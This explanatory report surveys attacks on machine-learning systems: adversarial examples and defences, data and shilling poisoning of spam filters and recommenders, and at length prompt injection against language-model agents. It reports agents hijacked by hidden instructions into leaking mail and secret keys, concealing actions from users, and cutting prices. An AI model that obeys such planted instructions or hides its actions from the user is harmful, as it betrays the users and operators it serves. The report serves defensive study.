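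Nasr and colleagues partly disagree with the sceptics. They accept that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest route, but argue that Gmail was an exception. Hiding what a malicious file does from an advanced scanner is slow, skilled work, whereas fooling the small public model in front of the scanner required changing only a handful of bytes. On this view, attackers will start to compute gradients when a system depends on a model that is easy to copy and sits in front of a harder defence. AI agents that can do the technical work may also make these attacks easier, though nobody has documented a criminal campaign of this type.

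### Adversarial training and its price

The obvious defence is to train the model on the attack. In adversarial training, the developer takes each training example, computes the most damaging change within ε, and trains the model to give the altered example its correct label. As a formula, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε

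where y is the correct label and the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum is an evasion attack on the model in its current state. If that attack takes ten steps, each round of training costs about eleven times as much as usual.

RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models listed there, which date from 2018 to 2024, with ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand categories.

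| Test, with the largest change allowed | Models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 brightness steps per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
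| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

These are averages, and older models lower them. The CIFAR-10 model most robust to changes of up to eight steps gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. The last column of the table is less certain than the others, because for about half of the models Bunzel had to use the known accuracy of a related design.

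Whether the robust model is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,300. A bank's identity check might meet that condition, but a photo-sorting app would not. This explains the slow adoption of adversarial training better than ignorance among practitioners does, especially as the attacks they see are mostly cropped pictures and wigs.

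Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or covers part of it.

### Defences with a guarantee

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a stronger attack will fail, which is a serious concern because many published defences have later been broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and circumvented seven. Many defences of that period made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the classifier's errors in place, and an attacker could still find those errors by approximating the gradient. Later work broke another 13 published defences.

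Randomized smoothing does offer a proof. Instead of classifying the input once, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the theorem, which guarantees that the answer stays the same for every input within a straight-line distance of

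R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pₐ is the probability of the most common answer and p_b is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the condition more simply, requiring the most common answer to have a probability above one half.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, and that 90% of the noisy copies of a picture come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spread a change of that size evenly could alter each value by about 0.012, or three of the 255 brightness steps. The guarantee holds against every possible attack within that distance. It doesn't cover a change of eight steps to every value, the limit in the RobustBench test, which is a distance of 1.74.

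More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. A diffusion model, the type of AI used to generate images, can clean up each noisy copy first. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned pictures differ from those the classifier was trained on, and improved the certified results by training the classifier on the worst of them. Even so, smoothing usually guarantees the answer for only some inputs. The defender also has to classify each input many times, which is a problem for a service that scans billions of emails a day. Formal verification, which checks a network's arithmetic directly, also gives guarantees but becomes too slow for large networks.

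All these guarantees depend on ε being a sensible measure of what an attacker can do. That is reasonable for a picture that has to look unchanged, but other attackers can make much larger changes. Removing the logo from a phishing page changes many pixels, and a malware author can rewrite a whole file as long as it still runs.

### Making evasion cost more

Given these limits, Nasr and colleagues set the more modest goal of ensuring that Magika was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's system. Retraining it from a new random start was not enough, because attacks developed on substitute models still worked. Their defence relies on keeping a small set of secrets from the attacker, much as encryption relies on a secret key. An attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against this defence, which Google has deployed.

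The byte count overstates the improvement. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and the researchers found that most common file formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes, so 50 bytes are as easy to hide as 13. The actual improvement is that four out of five attempts at that size still fail, and the attacker has to train several models to do even that well.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue for judging defences by this kind of cost. Of the 88 papers they found on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none of them counted the attacker's working time. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. Facebook's layers also raise the cost, because a spammer has to get past all of them, and each one combines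 machine learning with other techniques.

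## Hidden instructions that redirect language models and agents

A language model is easier to attack than a classifier in one respect, because it responds to ordinary sentences. An attacker can write instructions and leave them where the model will read them, whereas evading a classifier requires finding a change that moves an input across a decision boundary.

### Instructions and data in one stream

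An LLM receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the attack to this design, because nothing in the sequence separates the developer's standing instructions from a user's request or a web page.

Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input and train the model to prioritize the operator's text over the user's, and both over outside text. But this ranking is a learned tendency, like the model's refusals, and no other part of the software enforces it. An LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel, whereas a well-written database program sends its commands and a customer's typed name through separate channels, so a name that looks like a command is still treated as a name.

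In a direct injection, the user types the overriding instructions. A customer might get a shop's chatbot to offer a discount that its system prompt forbids. Jailbreaks that seek help with crimes work in much the same way.

### From a planted email to a leak

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to describe indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in something the model reads. They demonstrated it on test applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Bing Chat followed instructions on the page even when they were invisible to people. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw attacks on assistants that can read and send email.

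The attacker sends an email that looks like a newsletter but contains instructions for the assistant to find certain messages and forward them to an outside address. Nothing happens until the user asks whether anything urgent has come in. The software then fetches the new mail and adds it to the model's input. If the injection works, the model outputs a request to search the mailbox instead of a summary. The software runs the search and adds the results to the input. The model then requests an email sending those results to the attacker, and the software sends it. Finally, the model writes the summary, and the user sees a normal reply. No password check or access rule blocks the attack, because the user had given the assistant permission to search and send mail.

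This theft needs three things: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger can write, and a channel for sending data out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". The channel is easy to overlook because it doesn't have to be email. When an app loads an image from the web, it sends the image's address to a server, and the address can contain stolen text.

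Hidden instructions can also do harm when a system has no access to private data. They can make an agent change prices or delete files, or make a chatbot with no tools give bad advice.

### EchoLeak, coding agents and paper reviewers

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send one email. Its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let them through. When the recipient later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The attacker's instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it had into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, the request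 sent that information to the attacker.

Microsoft had prepared for this trick. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the page loaded images only from approved addresses. But the researchers found a link format that the first check missed, and an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address for them. The victim didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. It could repair the link and image checks like any other bug, but no such repair exists for the model's tendency to act on instructions in an email.

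Many projects on GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code, have an AI coding agent that runs automatically, for example to check each proposed change for security problems. On a public project anybody can propose a change or write a comment, so the agent reads text from strangers. In 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan and Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University planted instructions in such text. According to infosecge's *Comment and Control*, one family of these injections compromised Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

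These agents need secret keys to do their work, and the injections got them to reveal keys on GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no server to receive them. (The attack's name, "comment and control", is a pun on "command and control", the term for the servers through which hackers direct infected machines.) A firewall that blocked unknown websites would not have helped, because the agents must be able to write to GitHub. The blog describes this as the first injection finding that a vendor had predicted in its own system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model.

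The third case involved attempts to influence peer review rather than theft. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers on a preprint server, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white letters or tiny type that people overlook but chatbots can read, told AI tools to give a favourable review or to leave out the paper's weaknesses. Conferences and journals rely on experts to judge papers, and some experts had begun to pass this work to chatbots, often against the rules.

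A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo who co-wrote one of the papers defended the hidden text as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers. That isn't very convincing, since text meant only to catch them could have told the chatbot to include an odd phrase instead of praise. A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST called the practice inappropriate and said their paper would be withdrawn from a conference. The hidden text could do harm even if the chatbots had no private data and no way to send information out, because an editor might rely on the review.

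### Planted memories and poisoned tools

Many assistants save notes about a user and insert them into the prompts of later conversations. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could copy itself into these notes and so outlast the conversation it arrived in.

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were trying hidden instructions as a form of marketing. Some websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days the researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction.

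When the trick works, the user may not notice, because the effect appears weeks later as a normal-looking recommendation of a clinic or an investment firm. Training a model to distrust web pages doesn't help much, since the click submits the text as if the user had typed it. Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning", but it isn't data poisoning, and deleting the note ends the effect. Criminals could use the same method. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one team used a poisoned memory.

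Agents also read the descriptions of the tools they use, and strangers write many of these descriptions. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 by Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such threats. Of the agent skills (files of instructions that teach an agent a task) that the company flagged as suspicious, 26% contained tool poisoning or prompt injection, and none ran code during installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would have missed these attacks.

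### Two large contests

The best measurements come from public red-teaming contests, in which volunteers attack AI systems with the developers' consent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. These can't be rates per attempt, because only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. The gap still suggests that models of that period were much better at resisting attacks from their users than attacks hidden in documents.

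A later contest focused on indirect injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Each scenario stopped a conversation just as the agent was about to receive outside text, and the participant wrote part of that text. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid this from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the injection makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

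Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Gemini succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, but attacks on Opus did so in only 13. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

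Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model also worked on others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in how developers train models to follow instructions in general, and that training alone won't remove it.

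Their rates are not estimates of real-world risk. Participants saw the conversation, knew which action to aim for and got immediate feedback. A stranger sending an email has none of these advantages. However, the rules excluded harmful attacks that left a trace in the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly double its official rate. Even if an injection works on only one assistant in 200, an attacker who emails 10,000 of them can expect about 50 successes.

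### Success rates over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, so developers often publish the chance of at least one success within k attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, that would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2026 contest, has turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for several companies' models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The formula would give about 38% for 15 attempts. The actual figure is lower because an attack soon works in some scenarios and nearly every attack fails in others, so extra attempts add little.

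Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resists hidden instructions when it operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A single success rate therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

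The next table shows the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The first column of figures comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as reported by Schneier and The Decoder, and the second comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
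| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

The only model in both columns has two quite different scores, perhaps because the companies used different attacks or settings. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Each company's own figures show a large improvement, and GPT-6 Astra's rate is two thirds lower than its predecessor's.

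But the benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks (1,810 in OpenAI's case), so it measures how well a model resists attacks that people had already found. Dziemian and colleagues also shared attacks from the contest with the developers, who may have trained newer models on similar ones.

Models have also resisted attacks in live or narrower tests. Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret file. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, although the volume of mail got the assistant's Google account suspended. If attacks had succeeded at the 0.5% rate recorded against Opus 4.5 in the contest, about 30 would have worked. However, the assistant's prompt explicitly forbade revealing the file, whereas attackers in the contest sought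 actions closely related to the agent's normal task, which are harder for a model to recognise as wrong.

### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the attacks were adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

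The attacks all used the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each came to working, and using the best ones to propose better ones. The researchers ran this loop with gradients, with a language model that learned from its scores, and with a search that mutated the best texts. They also held a contest with more than 500 people.

Two of the defences are meant to keep the model on the user's task. Spotlighting marks text according to whether the operator trusts it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Standard benchmark attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step towards what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request does nothing to stop that.

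Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defence on its own, whereas a real product may combine several. They justify the first choice by arguing that a defence is not secure in any strong sense if a day's work on a cluster of chips can break it. That is a fair standard for published claims, but the cost of an attack still matters, as it did with Gmail, to an operator who wants to know whether a fraudster will bother.

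### Training models to resist

OpenAI has responded by training its models against an adaptive attacker. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an automated attacker that looked for weaknesses in its browser agent so that staff could fix them first. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger version, a model that earns a reward whenever it makes another model fail, for example by getting it to follow an injected instruction. The defending models train alongside GPT-Red and earn rewards for resisting its attacks while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, but keeps GPT-Red private.

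In a copy of the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

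Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model had trained against GPT-Red. Contest attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 20–27% of cases. OpenAI later built a test in which an agent with a browsing task comes across a message board containing improper instructions, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to normal use, but it shows that resistance to one kind of planted text may not carry over to another.

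Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained separate copies of the small model Qwen3-4B on successful attacks from two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other model in 11. The test was small, but the model trained on the larger set did worse in three of the four setups. The researchers think their tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the extra examples taught the model little.

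PIPETTE rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

Some defences also stop the agent from doing its job. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16% of the time. An attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's assistant could exploit such a filter by getting it to discard useful mail.

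OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Schneier, a security expert, thinks prevention is impossible in the general case. An assistant has to let outside text influence its actions, or it could not move a meeting when a colleague emails to ask for a new time. The same request could be useful information or an attack, depending on what the user wants and who wrote it, and the assistant may not be able to tell which from the words alone.

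### Limiting what an agent can do

The alternative is to assume that some injections will work and restrict what they can achieve. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of the following unless a person supervises it: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate outside. An agent that reads strangers' emails and the company's files could not send anything without supervision. The rule is simple to check, but it prevents unsupervised agents from doing many of the tasks people want them for, such as both reading and replying to email.

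A softer limit is to have the agent ask the user before it does anything important. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which included ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without a confirmation policy and in 7.4% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). These tests covered mistakes of every kind, not just injections. The policy is also an instruction to the model, so an injection could in principle override it. A confirmation step enforced by separate software is stronger, as long as the user reads the request before approving it.

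The most thorough approach uses software outside the model to enforce the separation between instructions and data that the model lacks. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, uses information flow control, an older computer security technique. The software labels each piece of data according to where it came from and who may see it, and anything derived from that data inherits the label. Before the agent acts, the software checks the labels against a fixed rule. For example, if an outsider's email has influenced the choice of recipient, the software can stop the agent from sending a confidential file, however persuasive the email was.

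CaMeL, a related design that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers published in 2025, uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the outside text but has no tools, so it can fill in a value, such as a date, but can't add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It struggles most when the outside text has to determine the steps, such as when a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests.

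A guarantee like this holds even against an attacker who has studied the defence, which training has not achieved so far. But it covers only the actions that the rules describe, and somebody has to write rules for every tool. Despite the results of the email challenge, Willison advises against using a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. Rules about actions also don't protect the text of an answer. A chatbot with no tools can still write a glowing review because of instructions hidden in a paper, and an editor's best protection is a reviewer who has read the paper.

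## Fake accounts and false feedback that retrain live systems

Many AI systems keep learning after their release. A spam filter retrains on the messages people report, a shop's recommender on what customers buy, and a search engine's autocomplete on what people type. Anyone who uses such a system adds to its training data, so an attacker can poison that data without breaking into anything. Retraining on the poisoned data changes the model's parameters, which altered inputs and hidden instructions don't do. However, the attacker can't delete other people's data and has to outweigh it.

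### Dragging an average

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever is too far from normal. Banks use such detectors to spot card fraud, and companies use them to spot break-ins. Suppose a detector tracks a single number whose honest values average 0. It accepts anything within 3 of the mean, flags the rest, and recalculates the mean every week from the values it accepted. An attacker wants it to accept a value of 5.

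Sending a 5 straight away achieves nothing, because the detector flags it and leaves it out of the next calculation. Instead, the attacker sends values right at the edge. If a share f of the week's data comes from the attacker, the first recalculation moves the mean from 0 to 3f. The edge moves too, so the following week the attacker can send 3f + 3. In general,

new mean = f × (old mean + 3) + (1 − f) × 0

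The mean stops moving when the old and new values are equal, which happens at

mean = 3f / (1 − f)

An attacker with 10% of the data moves the mean to 0.30 in the first week and 0.33 in the second, but barely moves it after that, however long the attack continues. The mean must reach 2 before a 5 is accepted, and an attacker needs 40% of the data to move it that far. Patel calls this gradual approach by its common name, the "boiling frog" strategy.

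Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved a general version of this limit. They also calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to get each of 20 types of real exploit past a detector trained on genuine web requests, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. These shares are far below 40% because the exploits lay only just outside the boundary, like values between 3.2 and 3.5 in the example, and attacks that close are the easiest to make the detector accept.

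The formula assumes that the detector accepts all honest data, but the detector starts rejecting some of it as the mean moves. With the mean at 2, the detector accepts values from −1 to 5. If honest values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it flags 16% of them. Those values drop out of the training data, which raises the attacker's share and lets the mean drift further.

The number of planted values an attacker needs also depends on how much past data the detector keeps. If it averages every value it has received, the number grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the mean. If it keeps only a fixed number of recent values, and the attacker supplies all the new ones, the number grows only in proportion to that distance. Operators still tend to discard old data, because honest behaviour changes and a detector that keeps all its data adapts slowly.

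### When a small minority is enough

An average resists a small minority of planted values because each one can move it only slightly and the more numerous honest values keep moving it back. This protection depends on plenty of honest data. An attacker who needs to supply 40% of all values has to send two for every three honest ones. That is about 667,000 a week against a service that receives a million honest values a week, but only 60 against a small office server that receives 90.

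New items have the same weakness. If a product has 400 honest reviews averaging two stars, six fake five-star reviews raise its average to 2.04. If it has only four honest reviews with the same average, the six fakes raise it to 3.8.

Autocomplete is vulnerable to manipulation on terms that few people search for. Patel describes a hypothetical attack in which fake users teach it to suggest the word "fraud" after a company's name. A few hundred fake searches would have little effect on a famous company that millions of people search for, but they could easily outnumber the genuine searches for a local building firm. The firm's owner may not notice until customers ask about the suggestion.

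Some phone keyboards use federated learning, which makes poisoning harder to detect. Each phone trains a small model on its owner's typing and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server, which averages them. Fake phones can send false changes, and the operator can't inspect the text behind them because it never leaves the phone.

### Poisoning spam filters

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were Bayesian, meaning they learned how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail and combined these figures into a score. At a conference at MIT in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming reported that only 0.04% of spam messages padded with random words got past such a filter.

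The same year, researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada added common English words to the spam used for training. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and flagged more good mail. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. This annoyed the filter's users but didn't directly help a spammer.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker could cause this side effect deliberately. If a filter misfiles enough good mail, its owner turns it off and receives all the spam. The researchers attacked SpamBayes, a popular free filter, with emails containing a dictionary's worth of words. The filter was trained on these emails, correctly labeled as spam. With only 101 of them among 10,000 training messages, it misfiled so much legitimate mail that most people would have gained nothing from using it.

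This is consistent with the lesson about small minorities, because the 1% understates the attacker's share of the training data. The filter learns from words, and each attack email contained about 90,000 of them. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the other mail combined, or more than 85% of the total. To limit an attacker's share, an operator therefore has to measure it in the units the model learns from.

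Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which trains the filter to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words the email will contain and sends spam containing them. With 100 attack emails aimed at a mailbox of 5,000 messages, and half the words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by a Google researcher, gives the clearest report from a large live filter. Gmail lets users mark a message as "not spam", and advanced spammer groups regularly submitted large numbers of false reports to try to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein doesn't report that any of them worked. Because so many honest users were reporting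 mail correctly, the spammers faced the same numerical limit as the 10% attacker above.

### How fake accounts push a recommendation

Researchers often call a Sybil attack on a recommender a shilling attack. The fake accounts promote an item or bury a competitor's. *SemanticShield*, a paper on detecting such accounts, describes the attacker's task as two nested problems. As a formula, *SemanticShield* (2025) has the attacker choose false interactions F that maximise

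promotion(θ), where θ = the parameters that minimise loss(θ, R ∪ F)

Here R is the genuine data, and promotion measures how highly the system ranks the attacker's item. The attacker therefore has to predict what the system will learn from the genuine and false data together.

How the attack works depends on how the system makes recommendations. Some systems predict a user's ratings from those of similar users. To predict how Ana would rate a film, such a system might find the 20 people most like her who have rated it, work out how far each of them rated it above or below their own usual score, and add the average difference to Ana's usual score. A fake account whose other ratings look ordinary can resemble a great many users at once.

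New films are the easiest to push because only people who have rated a film can help to predict its rating. Suppose that three genuine users have rated a film, each one star below their usual score, and that 17 fake accounts have rated it 1.4 stars above theirs. If all 20 count equally, the average difference is

(3 × (−1) + 17 × 1.4) / 20 = +1.04

The system now expects Ana to rate the film about one star higher than she usually rates films, although every genuine viewer disliked it. If thousands of people had rated the film, the fake accounts would have to compete with them for the 20 places.

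Other recommenders match similar items, as in "people who bought this also bought". Attackers exploit these by having fake accounts interact with both the target item and a popular one, so that the system links the two.

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) compared user matching with item matching using about a million ratings by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. Lam and Riedl added up to 100 fake accounts, about 1.3% of the number of real users, to promote 22 films. With user matching, the number of those films in the average user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5. With item matching, it rose from 0.24 to at most 0.79. Using 500 similar users instead of 20 made the attack on user matching slightly easier overall.

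Films with few ratings gained the most under user matching. However, each fake account rated every film on the site, which Lam and Riedl admit an operator could easily spot.

### Share of fake accounts and change in ranking

Later experiments targeted systems that use neural networks. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) measured the hit ratio, the share of genuine users who see the promoted item in their top ten recommendations. It tested films with fewer than six ratings, using a set of 943 users and 1,682 films.

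| Fake accounts, as a share of genuine users | Hit ratio, fake accounts with random other ratings | Hit ratio, other ratings chosen with full knowledge of the system | Genuine users reached by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5% (5 accounts) | 0.02% | 0.07% | 1 |
| 1% (9 accounts) | 0.03% | 0.19% | 2 |
| 3% (28 accounts) | 0.13% | 1.11% | 10 |
| 5% (47 accounts) | 0.25% | 2.06% | 19 |

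Before the attack, the system never recommended the target film. Afterwards, it recommended the film about 3.5 times as often as the average film, which appears in 0.6% of users' top tens. But the attack used 47 fake accounts to reach about 19 people, even though the attacker knew the system's design and training data. On a larger dataset with 6,040 users, about 300 fake accounts, equal to 5% of genuine users, got the target film into only 0.6% of top tens, or about 36 people's.

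*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which language-model agents run the fake accounts as a coordinated group, without knowing the recommender's internals. On the same set of 943 users, one type of recommender showed unpopular films to 0.18% of genuine users before the attack and 4.0% after. The best earlier method reached 1.36% with the same number of fake accounts. On Amazon review data, the same type of recommender went from 0.04% to 1.6%.

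Five detectors caught only 30–35% of these accounts on the film data, compared with 62–92% for three earlier attacks. However, the detectors' overall accuracy was at most 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the low detection rate may be partly due to detectors poorly suited to the test and not only to the agents evading detection.

All these experiments used recommenders trained on public data. A real platform also looks at payment details, network addresses and how long people watch, so the same fake accounts would probably have less effect there. They might have more effect on a platform's newest items, which have even fewer genuine ratings.

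### The trade in fake engagement

People faked popularity long before recommenders used machine learning to measure it. Lam and Riedl recall that in 2001 Sony Pictures admitted to promoting films with quotes from invented critics, and that eBay users bought good ratings from one another. Patel's 2019 examples include a fake restaurant that became the top-rated one in London on TripAdvisor.

Sellers of fake engagement can use the same pool of accounts for many customers, which spreads the cost of setting them up. According to Patel, attackers may use throwaway accounts before a campaign to learn how a system works and what it detects. Bots also boost posts in social media feeds, as in the Doppelgänger campaign described earlier.

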